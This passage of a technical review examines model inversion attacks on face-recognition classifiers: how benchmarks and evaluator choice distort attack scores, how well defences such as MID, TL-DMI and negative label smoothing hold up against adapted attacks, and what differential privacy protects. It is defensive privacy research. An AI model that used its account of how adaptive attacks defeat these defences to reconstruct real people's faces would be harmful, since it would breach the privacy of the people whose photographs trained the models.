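Comparing architectures raises another problem, because the network that scores the reconstructions has an architecture too. Qiu and colleagues' benchmark includes two comparisons that seem to contradict each other. The first uses images of 64 by 64 pixels and the second uses 224 by 224. Each column heading gives the target model's test accuracy.

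| Attack | VGG-16, small images (87.8%) | ResNet-152, small images (98.2%) | ResNet-152, larger images (92.2%) | MaxViT, larger images (94.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 1.3% | 15.3% | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| KED-MI | 7.4% | 40.4% | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| IF-GMI | 20.8% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 40.8% |
| PPA | 26.3% | 84.4% | 91.3% | 52.2% |
| PLG-MI | 46.5% | 99.8% | 92.6% | 32.2% |

On small images, the more accurate network leaks far more under every attack, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. On larger images, the more accurate network, MaxViT, leaks less under every attack. MaxViT combines convolutional layers with the attention layers used in language models. The order is the same in both comparisons for the benchmark's three other attacks, which the table leaves out.

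The choice of evaluation classifier might explain part of both results. The evaluator was ResNet-50 for small images, a close relative of ResNet-152, and Inception-v3 for larger ones, which, as a convolutional network, is more like ResNet-152 than MaxViT is. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiment, the evaluator was a version of face.evoLVe, also the target that appeared most exposed. If misleading patterns transfer more easily between similar networks, attack accuracy will be inflated most for targets that resemble the evaluator.

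Ho and colleagues tested how often images that mislead one classifier also mislead others. They began with reconstructions that PPA had made from a ResNet-18 and selected those that Gemini judged not to show the target person. They then gave these images to two other classifiers trained on the same people. Inception-v3 assigned 89% of them to the target person, and MaxViT assigned 74%. As a control, the researchers paired each of a set of ordinary photographs of strangers with a random name from the training data. The classifiers chose that name less than 1% of the time.

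Ho and colleagues compare these false positives to a kind of adversarial example in which an image changes completely but the model's prediction stays the same. They argue that the patterns carry over from the target to the evaluator because both learned the same task from the same photographs. The lower figure for MaxViT is consistent with the idea that similar design also matters, though two evaluators are too few to establish it.

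Human judgements also differ from the standard scores. Qiu and colleagues showed 160 people real photographs of a person beside reconstructions from 12 attacks and asked them to choose the three most similar. PLG-MI and PPA have almost the same attack accuracy on larger images, but people chose PPA's reconstructions 56% of the time and PLG-MI's 33%. Mirror, another attack, has an accuracy of only 35%, but people chose its reconstructions 49% of the time. Some participants may have preferred images that looked more realistic, so these percentages may partly reflect realism as well as likeness.

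### Scoring the same models again

Ho and colleagues re-scored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini. Six of these set-ups used the same attack (PPA), private photographs (FaceScrub) and public photographs, and differed only in the target model.

| Target model | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, standard evaluator | Attack accuracy, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | about 95.0% | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-152 | about 95.4% | 86.8% | 30.3% |
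| ResNet-101 | 94.9% | 84.7% | 28.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | not reported | 83.4% | 47.2% |
| MaxViT | about 94.6% | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | about 94.7% | 72.4% | 27.4% |

Ho and colleagues give a test accuracy only for ResNet-101. The accuracies for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 come from Koh and colleagues, who belong to the same research group and used the same data and attack. The accuracies for ResNet-18 and MaxViT are only a rough guide, because they come from Torp and colleagues and from Qiu and colleagues, who trained their own copies of the models.

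The six targets' scores span 19 points under the standard evaluator, but five of them are within 3 points of each other under Gemini. ResNet-18 drops from first place to fifth, and MaxViT no longer appears safer than ResNet-152. These five networks seem to have nearly the same test accuracy, so comparing them shows little about the effect of accuracy. The comparison does suggest that size matters little, since ResNet-152 has about five times as many parameters as ResNet-18.

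The exception is MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones. Its standard version has about 3.5 million parameters, compared with about 60 million for ResNet-152. It ranks fourth under the standard evaluator but first under Gemini, by 17 points.

Four groups of re-scored set-ups use much the same types of network as Zhang and colleagues' original comparison. The targets are VGG16, IR152 (a 152-layer residual network) and FaceNet64 (from the face.evoLVe project). All three recognise people from CelebA. Each cell below gives the standard evaluator's figure first, then Gemini's.

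| Attack and public photographs | VGG16 | IR152 | FaceNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI, other people from CelebA | 73.1% → 69.5% | 79.3% → 66.7% | 80.5% → 65.7% |
| KED-MI, a different collection | 42.5% → 38.1% | 52.2% → 37.7% | 54.6% → 36.1% |
| LOMMA, other people from CelebA | 90.1% → 79.9% | 90.4% → 79.8% | 92.0% → 78.7% |
| LOMMA, a different collection | 63.1% → 55.3% | 77.7% → 44.9% | 72.1% → 46.3% |

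In all four rows, VGG16 is the least exposed network under the standard evaluator and the most exposed under Gemini. Its lead under Gemini is less than 3 points in three rows, and only about a tenth of a point in one of them. But Ho and colleagues repeated the Gemini scoring three times, and VGG16 had the highest average in every row. Even if the small leads are unreliable, the standard evaluator's ranking does not hold under Gemini.

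This is also a problem for the accuracy explanation. In Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, a VGG-16 trained on CelebA reached 88.2% test accuracy and a ResNet-152 reached 93.7%. If Ho and colleagues' targets differ similarly in accuracy, the least accurate network was no safer than the others.

### How far to trust the new scores

Gemini is more accurate than the standard evaluator but still makes many mistakes. Ho and colleagues asked four people to label 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. In another comparison with human judgement, the false-positive rate was 15% for Gemini and 44% for the standard evaluator.

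A false-positive rate of 23% matters a great deal when the score itself is only 28%. If Gemini made errors at the same rates in every set-up, and the true share of successful reconstructions was p, its score would be

0.952p + 0.229(1 − p).

ResNet-18's score of 28.4% would then correspond to a true success rate of about 8%, and MobileNet-V2's 47.2% to about 34%. But the false-positive rate can't be the same in every experiment. When IF-GMI used portraits from artworks as its public images, Gemini accepted only 1.6% of the reconstructions, so its false-positive rate there was at most about 2%. If the rate also varies between target models, it could create false differences in their scores or hide real ones.

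The wording of the question also affects the score. Ho and colleagues tried three phrasings and got an average score of 29.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. That standard deviation is as large as the whole spread among the five similar networks, though a change of wording might raise or lower all their scores together. Changing the reference photographs mattered much less, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. ResNet-18 scored 29.1% when they used the newer Gemini 2.5, close to the original 28.4%.

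MobileNet-V2's lead is much larger than these variations, but it comes from one trained network, scored once, and the researchers left it out of their repeat runs. Its test accuracy is also missing, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of accuracy. The result is a good reason not to assume that a small network is safe, but it isn't enough to conclude that small networks leak more.

### Which kind of power the experiments support

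Of the three meanings of "power", capacity has the weakest evidence linking it to greater leakage. Larger networks leaked more in some comparisons and less in others. Merging the branches of a RepVGG network removed parameters without changing its leakage, and the ranking that first suggested a size effect did not hold after re-scoring.

There is better evidence that more accurate models leak more, but mainly when the architecture stays the same. Zhang and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Torp and colleagues found that a network leaked more when it had learned its task better. The evidence across different architectures is mixed. Koh and colleagues found a strong correlation across 15 networks, but it relies on the standard evaluator, and Gemini's scores for VGG16 suggest the opposite.

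Comparisons within one architecture also rely on the standard evaluator. The problem may be less serious there, because a fully trained ResNet-152 and one stopped early resemble the evaluator's design equally. But longer training could still change how many misleading images an attack produces and how easily they fool the evaluator. Researchers could test this by having Gemini or people re-score the reconstructions from Torp and colleagues' early-stopped and fully trained networks.

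There is almost no direct evidence on whether classifiers with more predictive power, as the theorem defines it, leak more. Zhang and colleagues' experiments use a measure based on test accuracy, which can differ widely from the theorem's measure when a model is overconfident. Any link between test accuracy and leakage may also be due to another property. Torp and colleagues propose that the real cause is how much a network relies on features that people can see.

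## Can a classifier be accurate and still hard to invert?

Several defences seem to lower a model's leakage without lowering its accuracy, which would be impossible if the two were inseparable. A fair test compares each defended network with an undefended one of the same accuracy, because less accurate networks, such as those stopped early in training, tend to leak less even without a defence.

### Penalising dependence on the input

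Wang, Zhang and Jia proposed a defence called MID (mutual information regularization based defense), which changes the training loss to

average of −log p(y|x) + λ I(X; Ŷ).

The second term is the mutual information between the input X and the model's output Ŷ, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the input. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Attackers exploit the link between inputs and outputs, so weakening it should make inversion harder.

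A useful classifier can't bring this penalty to zero. If it always identifies the right person out of 1,000 equally common people, each output carries at least about 10 bits of information about the photograph (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). Training can remove only information beyond the person's name, such as differences in confidence between two photographs of the same person. The name alone may be enough for an attacker, who can try any number of images and keep those that the classifier labels with the target's name.

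Mutual information is impractical to compute for a deep network, so MID makes one hidden layer random and penalises the information that this layer carries about the input. The output depends on the input only through that layer, so the output can't carry more information about the input than the layer does.

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* that such a penalty works against training, which needs the outputs to depend on the inputs. When they raised the weight of a similar penalty from 5 to 20, a face recogniser's accuracy fell from about 85% to 0.15%. Their defence, BiDO, penalises dependence between the input and each hidden layer, but rewards dependence between each hidden layer and the correct label. Without the reward, accuracy was below 1%. BiDO usually measures dependence with a statistic called HSIC, which is high when similar inputs produce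 similar features in the layer.

Without a defence, a VGG16 trained on CelebA had an accuracy of 86.2%, and the KED-MI attack on it had an accuracy of 76%. BiDO lowered these figures to 80.4% and 47%, and MID lowered them to 78.7% and 70%. BiDO therefore protected the model better and reduced its accuracy less, but the reduction was still about 6 points. On handwritten digits, BiDO reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.3 points and cut attack accuracy from 43% to 4%. But digits are easy to classify, so a network can probably lose a lot of information about them before it makes mistakes.

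BiDO may not work for the reason its designers give. Torp and colleagues measured HSIC in a ResNet-152 trained with BiDO and found it slightly higher than in an undefended network. They then changed the penalty's weight until HSIC fell from about 74 to below 10 in three of the four layers they measured. Attack accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. The altered network was also slightly more accurate, which might account for the rise, but the large drop in HSIC did not make the network more private.

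### Changing how the network trains

Owners of face recognisers often start with a network trained on public images, then adjust every layer using private photographs. A defence called TL-DMI leaves the early layers unchanged and adjusts only the later ones. The network stays the same size, but the private data affects fewer of its parameters.

Negative label smoothing changes the training targets, which are normally a probability of 1 for the correct name and 0 for the rest. With a smoothing factor of −0.05 and 530 people, the targets become about 1.05 and −0.0001. No probability can reach these values, and the loss falls without limit as the probabilities of the wrong names approach 0. Training therefore makes the model extremely confident, which disturbs the confidence scores that attacks rely on.

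RoLSS removes the skip connections in a network's last stage, which Koh and colleagues found lowers leakage at similar accuracy. Trap-MID trains the model to give each name to any image containing a particular trigger pattern. The attacker's search then tends to find the trigger instead of the face.

Torp and colleagues attacked all of these with PPA, using ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub.

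| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88% |
| None, training stopped early | 91.7% | 63% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19% |
| Negative label smoothing | 90.6% | 16% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47% |

MID more than halved attack accuracy while lowering test accuracy by less than a point. Networks trained with TL-DMI or negative label smoothing leaked far less than the early-stopped network, which was only slightly more accurate. BiDO did no better than we would expect from early stopping. Linear interpolation between the two undefended networks gives an attack accuracy of about 70% at BiDO's test accuracy of 92.8%.

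### The same defences on an easier task

Qiu and colleagues got very different results in their benchmark. They also attacked ResNet-152 networks with PPA, but trained them on only the first 100 people in FaceScrub, which made the networks more accurate. They tried two recommended settings for each defence.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| MID | 95.6% to 96.7% | 99.0% to 100% |
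| BiDO | 97.4% to 98.0% | 96.8% to 98.6% |
| TL-DMI | 97.5% to 97.6% | 98.2% to 99.4% |
| Negative label smoothing | 96.4% to 96.7% | 94.9% to 97.1% |
| Removing skip connections | 95.9% to 96.8% | 85.7% to 86.1% |

Removing skip connections was the only change that made much difference. Qiu and colleagues conclude that leakage is strongly tied to accuracy and that current defences can't reduce leakage without making the model worse.

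That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A setting too weak to change a model much will preserve both its accuracy and its leakage, and the test doesn't rule out that a stronger setting would do better. Having fewer people also helps the attacker, because a reconstruction has to resemble the target more closely than it resembles 99 other people, instead of 529. These differences might explain why MID leaked 99% or more here but 39% in Torp and colleagues' test, though nobody has isolated the cause. At the least, a defence that works on one task with its recommended settings can fail completely on another.

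### Hiding a leak without removing it

A defence can also stop an attack without removing any information from the model. In the earlier six-unit example, descent from x = 4.5 reached the best minimum at x = 5. If the owner multiplies the network's score by 20, every prediction stays the same and the loss is still lowest at x = 5. But the model becomes so confident at x = 4.5 that the slope of the loss there shrinks from −0.547 to about −0.000000000006, and descent hardly moves. An attacker can restore the original search by dividing the score by 20.

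Real defences change more than the scale of the scores, but they may fail in the same way when an attacker adapts to them. Smith and colleagues tested this with two simple changes to PPA. They made its initial step size ten times larger and replaced its loss with either the ordinary identity loss or a version with negative label smoothing. The identity loss flattens as the target's probability approaches 1, but the smoothed version keeps a slope of about −0.05 with respect to the attacked class's logit. They kept the generator and the target models the same.

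The table gives results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. "Strongest attack" is the highest score among standard PPA and its two altered versions. The last column also gives the highest score among these three attacks, but uses an evaluator trained to resist small adversarial changes.

| Target model | Test accuracy | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Strongest attack, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
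| Undefended | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 36.4% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 58.1% |
| MIDRE (erases random parts of training photographs) | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 55.2% |
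| MixUp (trains on blends of two photographs) | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial training (trains on adversarially altered photographs) | 89.1% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 96.0% |

Negative label smoothing had looked like the best of these defences, but its leakage rose more than sixfold. Struppek and two colleagues, who had also worked on PPA, proposed this defence and tested it against altered attacks. According to Smith and colleagues, Struppek's team tried a larger step size and the ordinary identity loss separately, but never together. MixUp, a common way to improve accuracy, seemed to cut leakage by 34 points under the standard attack without reducing accuracy, but the cut was 6 points under the strongest attack.

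The gradients are further evidence that some of this information was already present. Smith and colleagues plotted the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel during the standard attack. For the network with negative label smoothing, the plots showed the outlines of eyes, a nose and a mouth, even though the attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time. Such plots are not a reliable test of privacy, because Trap-MID's showed much less of a face but its leakage still rose to 87.3%.

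The score stayed low, at 5.8%, only for a network given anti-adversarial training, which trains it to rely on patterns that people can't see. That network was also extremely easy to fool with adversarial examples.

### What survives the stronger attacks

The undefended network also leaked more under the altered attacks, so each defence should be compared with that network's 96.9%. Most defences still reduce leakage. MID is the best evidence that accuracy and leakage can be separated, because its network was slightly more accurate than the undefended one and leaked 38 percentage points less. The difference in leakage was about the same under the robust evaluator.

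However, MID's advantage shrank to 13 points on the same photographs with a different architecture, DenseNet-169. On CelebA, the ResNet-152 with MID was less accurate than the undefended one (80.2% compared with 84.5%) and leaked more (78.1% compared with 69.5%).

TL-DMI was more consistent. Across both architectures and both collections, it lowered the strongest attack's accuracy by 18 to 51 points and test accuracy by 3 to 7 points. Attack accuracy fell by between 4 and 12 points for each point of test accuracy lost, compared with about 6 for early stopping under the standard attack. Smith and colleagues did not include an early-stopped network, so it is unclear how much of TL-DMI's benefit an owner could get just by training for less time.

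These figures are still lower limits, because the alterations were simple and did not improve every attack. When Smith and colleagues applied them to IF-GMI, its accuracy against the undefended network fell from 97.6% to 90.8% or 78.1%, depending on the loss. Unaltered IF-GMI also recovered more from the networks defended with MIDRE and BiDO than any version of PPA did.

The choice of evaluator matters most for adversarial training. With the standard attack, switching from the usual evaluator to the robust one more than doubled the adversarially trained network's score, but cut the undefended network's from 82.3% to 46.3%. The robust evaluator was slightly less accurate on real photographs (93.3% compared with 96.9%), but that difference is too small to explain such large shifts. Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator as correct. They attribute the shifts to each evaluator best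 recognising the kind of pattern it has learned to use.

They also tested whether a model's resistance to adversarial changes predicts its leakage. They fitted a formula that predicts leakage from test accuracy and accuracy under three sizes of small adversarial change. They fitted it to 16 networks that were undefended or used MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, then applied it to 32 networks with other defences and training methods. Its typical error was 28 percentage points with the standard attack and evaluator, and 16 points with the strongest attack and the robust evaluator.

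An error of 16 points still leaves a lot unexplained. On FaceScrub, adversarial changes of at most 0.0005 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of both Trap-MID and TL-DMI to zero. But the strongest inversion attack scored 87.3% against Trap-MID and 45.9% against TL-DMI. Robustness predicted leakage much better than the alignment between a model's gradients and the surface of realistic images, which had seemed a promising explanation.

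### Blurring the answers

Some defences change only a network's outputs and leave the network itself unchanged. They can't stop an attacker who has the weights, because that attacker can run the network without the defence. They may be useful when outsiders can only send queries.

In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one such defence on a face recogniser that returns only a name. For each query, the system makes 100 noisy copies of the image, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common name. The attacker changes an image slightly and checks whether the name changes, so they learn little if small changes make no difference. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 21%, while the recogniser's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%. With more noise, the success rate fell to 4%, but accuracy fell further.

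These results look better than those for any of the training-time defences, but the attack was weaker and used its recommended settings. An attacker who knew about the noise might compensate with larger changes to the image. The accuracy figures also come from one photograph per person. A score of 100% is well above what such networks usually achieve on new CelebA photographs, so the true loss of accuracy could be larger.

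### What differential privacy hides

None of these defences comes with a proof that an unknown attack will fail. Differential privacy does offer a proof, but about something else. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible trained models,

Pr(M(S) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε Pr(M(S′) ∈ R) + δ.

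At ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. The limit rises to 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The usual way to train neural networks with this kind of guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each record's gradient at every training step and then adds random noise.

This noise can leave a general pattern almost unchanged. Suppose 4,500 of 5,000 patients with some diagnosis carry a gene variant. Adding or removing one patient changes the number of carriers by at most 1, so a hospital can publish that number with ε = 0.1 by adding random noise of about 10 in either direction. The published number barely depends on whether any particular patient took part, but it still shows that about 90% of people with the diagnosis carry the variant, which is what an inversion attacker wants to know.

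Zhang and colleagues tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits, training them with DP-SGD at several values of ε. Their GMI attack reconstructed digits better than a generator working without the target model, even at ε = 0.1. Stricter privacy barely weakened the attack, which sometimes did better at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1. They suggest that limiting what a network learns from single examples may lead it to learn the general features of a class, which inversion recovers. *GAMIN* (2019) reports a similar result, also on digits, for an attack without access to the weights.

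Digits are a weak test of privacy because everyone knows what a 7 looks like. A digit class also usually has thousands of images from many writers, so its general shape easily survives the noise that differential privacy adds. A face recogniser may have only 30 photographs of each person. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test faces, but found it hard to train a useful face recogniser with differential privacy.

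Two later experiments used faces. Wang, Zhang and Jia compared two networks with almost the same accuracy, one trained with DP-SGD (81.4%) and one with MID (80.8%). GMI's reconstructions from the DP-SGD network kept many of the target's facial features, while those from the MID network looked almost entirely different from the target. The images were compared by eye, and GMI is an early attack.

Jin and colleagues ran their name-only attack on face recognisers trained with DP-SGD. With the least noise, accuracy was 97.3% and the attack succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 73% against the ordinary model. Adding enough noise to reduce the attack's success to 17% also reduced accuracy to 61.7%. Even then, ε was about 3 million, so the formal guarantee was meaningless. The noise made inversion harder, but the experiment can't show what a meaningful ε would do, because the networks would probably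 have been useless long before reaching one.

### Protecting a person instead of a photograph

All these tests protected single records, which may be the wrong unit to protect. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. For someone with 30 photographs, ε = 0.1 per photograph gives ε = 3 for the person, which allows their photographs to change the probability of any result by a factor of up to about 20. With ε = 1 per photograph, the factor is up to about 10 trillion. *GAMIN* similarly compares hiding what a class looks like to hiding the membership of every record in it.

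The owner could instead apply the guarantee to each person's whole set of photographs, but that conflicts with the purpose of a face recogniser. Suppose a model recognises 1,000 people, including Ann. If it had trained without her photographs, it would name her correctly in a new photograph about one time in 1,000, by chance. With a person-level guarantee and a negligible δ, adding her photographs can multiply that probability by at most e^ε. Recognising her 95% of the time requires a factor of 950, so the guarantee can be no stricter than an ε of about 6.9.

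A model that diagnoses diseases doesn't have this conflict, because it can learn what a disease looks like from patients other than Ann. Person-level privacy could then hide whether her scans were in the training data.

Differential privacy works well against membership inference, the attack it is designed for. *DIME* (2026) tested five such attacks on an image generator trained on 1,000 face photographs. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 or 10, all five did little better than chance. *DIME* kept each person's photographs either all inside or all outside the training set, because a privacy guarantee for each photograph doesn't cover what a person's photographs have in common. A face recogniser has to learn those common features, and an inversion attack tries to recover them.

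## Is it accuracy, memorisation or visible features that makes a model invertible?

Accurate classifiers tend to leak more than inaccurate ones, but defences such as MID and TL-DMI show that two networks of similar accuracy can leak very different amounts. The cause may therefore be some other property that usually comes with accuracy. One candidate is memorisation, or how much the network stores about particular training photographs. Another is reliance on visible features, such as the shape of a nose, rather than patterns too faint to see.

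Torp and colleagues ran a series of experiments to separate these explanations, which make different predictions about three unusual kinds of network:

| Supposed cause of leakage | Network that has memorised shuffled names | Network trained on a small part of each photograph | Accurate network that relies on faint patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Leaks little | Leaks as much as any equally accurate network | Leaks a lot |
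| Memorisation | Leaks a lot | Leaks little | No clear prediction |
| Visible features | Leaks little | Leaks a lot if the remaining part still shows the face | Leaks little |

### Memorising shuffled names

The first test used the ResNet-152 that the researchers had trained on FaceScrub with shuffled names. It had memorised the assigned name for 99.6% of its training photographs but was right about only 0.1% of new ones.

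The researchers attacked the network trained with shuffled names using PPA. Attack accuracy means little here because the classes no longer correspond to people, so the researchers used FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, to measure how far each reconstruction was from the nearest training photograph of the attacked class. The average distance was 1.25, compared with 0.77 for a network trained with the right names and 1.06 for the TL-DMI network, which had an attack accuracy of only 19%. A ResNet-18 gave almost the same results.

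Memorisation alone therefore doesn't make a network invertible by this attack. That fits Zhang and colleagues' theorem, in which memorised details add nothing to predictive power unless they also hold for new cases. But we can't tell from this result whether accuracy or the use of visible features makes a network invertible, because shuffling the names destroyed both.

It also reveals little about individual records. After shuffling, each class contains photographs of many unrelated people, so the attack has no common likeness to find. The network had still stored a great deal about its training set. Given the name assigned to each photograph, Yeom and colleagues' simple membership test would correctly identify 99.6% of the training photographs and mistake only 0.1% of the others for training photographs.

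### Deleting most of each photograph

The opposite test limits what a network can memorise. Torp and colleagues gave a network an extra first layer that multiplied each pixel by an adjustable weight, and added a penalty that pushed the weights towards zero. Pixels that helped classification kept larger weights. The researchers then set every pixel whose weight fell below a threshold to zero and trained a new network on the resulting photographs. For ResNet-152, this removed 97.8% of the pixels, the same ones in every photograph.

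| ResNet-152 network | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, PPA | Attack accuracy, IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8% | 88% | 99% |
| Undefended, training stopped early | 91.7% | 63% | 89% |
| Trained on 2.2% of the pixels | 91.0% | 59% | 86% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19% | 42% |

The network trained without most of the pixels leaked almost as much as the early-stopped one, which was trained on all of them. The gap was larger for ResNet-18, at 55% compared with 62% under PPA. The TL-DMI model was trained on complete photographs and reached the same accuracy, but leaked far less. Neither accuracy nor the number of pixels used in training explains that difference.

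Deleting 97.8% of the pixels removes less than 97.8% of the information, however, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar and the procedure kept the most useful ones. Each photograph had 50,176 pixels, so about 1,100 remained, roughly the number in a 33-by-33 picture. That was enough for the network to learn to recognise people, and it may also be enough to show roughly what they look like.

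The attacker's generator could fill in the deleted pixels with what is typical of faces, which is a biased guess but often a good one. Some published privacy guarantees don't cover such guesses, because they only limit how precisely an unbiased estimator can reconstruct the training data. An estimator is unbiased if its errors average out to zero whatever the true values are. No unbiased estimator exists for pixels that never affected the network, so by this standard they are perfectly protected. The attack doesn't recover the actual pixels, and the researchers accept that such guarantees may work better against attacks that try to copy exact records.

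### Dependence on the input

A third test used HSIC, the measure of dependence that BiDO penalises. Its formula is

‖E[φ(X)ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ‖²,

where X is the input, Z is the output of one layer, and φ and ψ turn each into a long list of numerical features. The expression measures how strongly the two lists vary together, and it is zero if X and Z are independent.

Neither BiDO nor the more effective defences changed HSIC much. Across four layers of a ResNet-152, HSIC ranged from 71.7 to 72.7 with no defence, from 71.7 to 72.9 with TL-DMI, and from 71.6 to 73.6 with negative label smoothing, although both defences greatly reduced leakage. In a ResNet-18 with weakened skip connections, HSIC in one layer fell from 38 to 13, but the attack still succeeded 85% of the time.

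HSIC is evidently a poor guide to leakage. Information is still relevant, because an attacker can't learn anything from a network that holds no information about the people in its training set. HSIC may be too crude to measure the information that matters, since it gives nearly the same value for ResNet-152 networks that leak very different amounts.

### Features that people can and cannot see

A feature is robust if it still predicts the label after a small adversarial change to the input, and non-robust if it doesn't. Both kinds can help a classifier recognise new photographs.

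Suppose each image consists of 12,288 numbers between 0 and 1, and all of Ben's photographs have two peculiarities. His dark beard lowers 500 of the numbers by 0.3, and a faint pattern shifts every number up or down by 0.001. A classifier can detect either one by adding up the sizes of the shifts, which total 150 for the beard and about 12.3 for the pattern.

Suppose an adversary can change every number by up to 0.002. This can lower the beard's total by at most 1, to 149, but it can lower the faint pattern's total by 24.6, to −12.3, which counts as evidence against Ben. The beard is therefore a robust feature and the faint pattern a non-robust one. Either could identify Ben in an unaltered photograph, but only the beard would help someone recognise him in a reconstruction.

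Adversarial training teaches a network to classify altered photographs correctly, so it discourages reliance on faint patterns. If visible features cause leakage, adversarial training should make a network easier to invert even when it lowers accuracy.

In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. The adversarially trained network was less accurate on new photographs than the ordinary one (78.5% compared with 84.9%). They attacked both by changing the pixels of a plain grey image, without using a generator. The attack produced single, recognisable objects from the adversarially trained network, but only repeated fragments with little meaning from the ordinary one.

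The ordinary network classified the changing image as a bird after 3 steps, and the robust network after 1,136. Faint patterns can make the ordinary network classify an image as a bird, and almost any image needs only a small change to contain them. The search therefore succeeds before the image shows anything recognisable.

Mejia and colleagues then gave the bird image reconstructed from the robust network to the ordinary network, which gave it a bird score of 21. Training images scored 11 on average, and the ordinary network's own reconstruction scored 150. The ordinary network had evidently learned what a bird looks like too, but faint patterns raised its score so much more that the search never produced a visible bird.

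*Robust or Private?* is limited because it compared only a few networks, judged the images largely by eye, and used classes of objects instead of people. The robust network also trained for twice as long and overfitted more, so Yeom and colleagues' theory could explain part of the result. However, *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) also reports that adversarial training may increase leakage as the permitted changes grow.

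Later results for faces are less clear, because Smith and colleagues' two evaluators gave conflicting results on whether adversarially trained recognisers leak more than undefended ones. FaceNet distances don't settle the matter, since the ranking changes with the attack. On FaceScrub, the more mildly trained of the two adversarially trained networks gave closer likenesses than the undefended network under standard PPA (a distance of 0.76 compared with 0.81), but the undefended network gave closer ones under the strongest attack (0.71 compared with 0.76).

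### Predicting leakage from robustness

Torp and colleagues looked for the same link among defended networks. They measured robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a network still classifies correctly under four adversarial attacks. These attacks alter each number in the image by at most ε to change the network's answer. At the usual ε of 0.031, almost every network failed on every photograph, so the researchers also used much smaller values of ε.

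They then fitted a linear formula to 18 networks that were undefended or used MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. It predicts attack accuracy under PPA from a constant and four measurements:

| Measurement | Change in attack accuracy per point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | −0.011 | −1.04 to 1.02 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | 2.299 | 0.70 to 3.90 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | 0.211 | −0.02 to 0.45 |
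| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 | 0.795 | 0.02 to 1.57 |

The formula accounts for about 93% of the variation in leakage, with an average error of 4.7 points. Test accuracy alone accounts for about 43%, and the researchers conclude that it adds little or nothing once robust accuracy is known.

The data don't support such a strong conclusion. The estimate for test accuracy is close to zero, but its interval is wide. Over the range of test accuracy in these networks (62.5% to 95.8%), the interval includes differences in leakage of up to about 34 points in either direction.

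Part of the reason is that the formula includes accuracy twice, as test accuracy and as robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is measured here with a change of 0.00001, about one four-hundredth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, so it is nearly the same as test accuracy. The two figures differ by less than 5 points in 15 of the 18 networks, and the other three all use MID. The regression therefore has little basis for dividing the effect between them. If both rise by 10 points and the other two measurements stay the same, predicted leakage rises by about 8 points.

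Similar regressions give very different estimates of accuracy's effect. Torp and colleagues also fitted a version that predicts the odds of a successful reconstruction. With robust accuracy held fixed, 10 extra points of test accuracy multiply those odds by 0.98 under PPA and by 0.48 under IF-GMI. When Smith and colleagues refitted this version to a slightly different set of 16 networks, the factor was 1.9 for standard PPA and 3.0 for the strongest attack, or 0.98 and 1.4 with their robust evaluator. These estimates vary too much to show that accuracy is irrelevant.

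The original formula also fails on other kinds of networks. When Smith and colleagues applied it unchanged to 32 networks with different defences and training methods, its typical error rose from 5 to 34 points. Their refitted formula did better but still doesn't fit some networks. For example, a ResNet-152 trained with MixUp had a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 0.0025, yet the strongest attack scored 90.6% against it.

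Such cases are compatible with the idea that visible features cause leakage. Low robust accuracy means that faint patterns can change a network's answers, but the network may still use visible features. A network trained with Trap-MID, for example, responds to hidden triggers and can also learn what people look like.

### Training a network to use faint patterns

A regression can't establish cause, so Torp and colleagues changed the features directly. Their method, anti-adversarial training, takes a photograph x of one person, say Ann, and picks another name at random, say Ben. It finds a tiny change δ to the photograph that makes the network more likely to predict "Ben", then trains the network to label the altered photograph "Ben". The photograph still looks like Ann to a person, so the network can learn this label only by giving the faint pattern δ more weight than the visible face.

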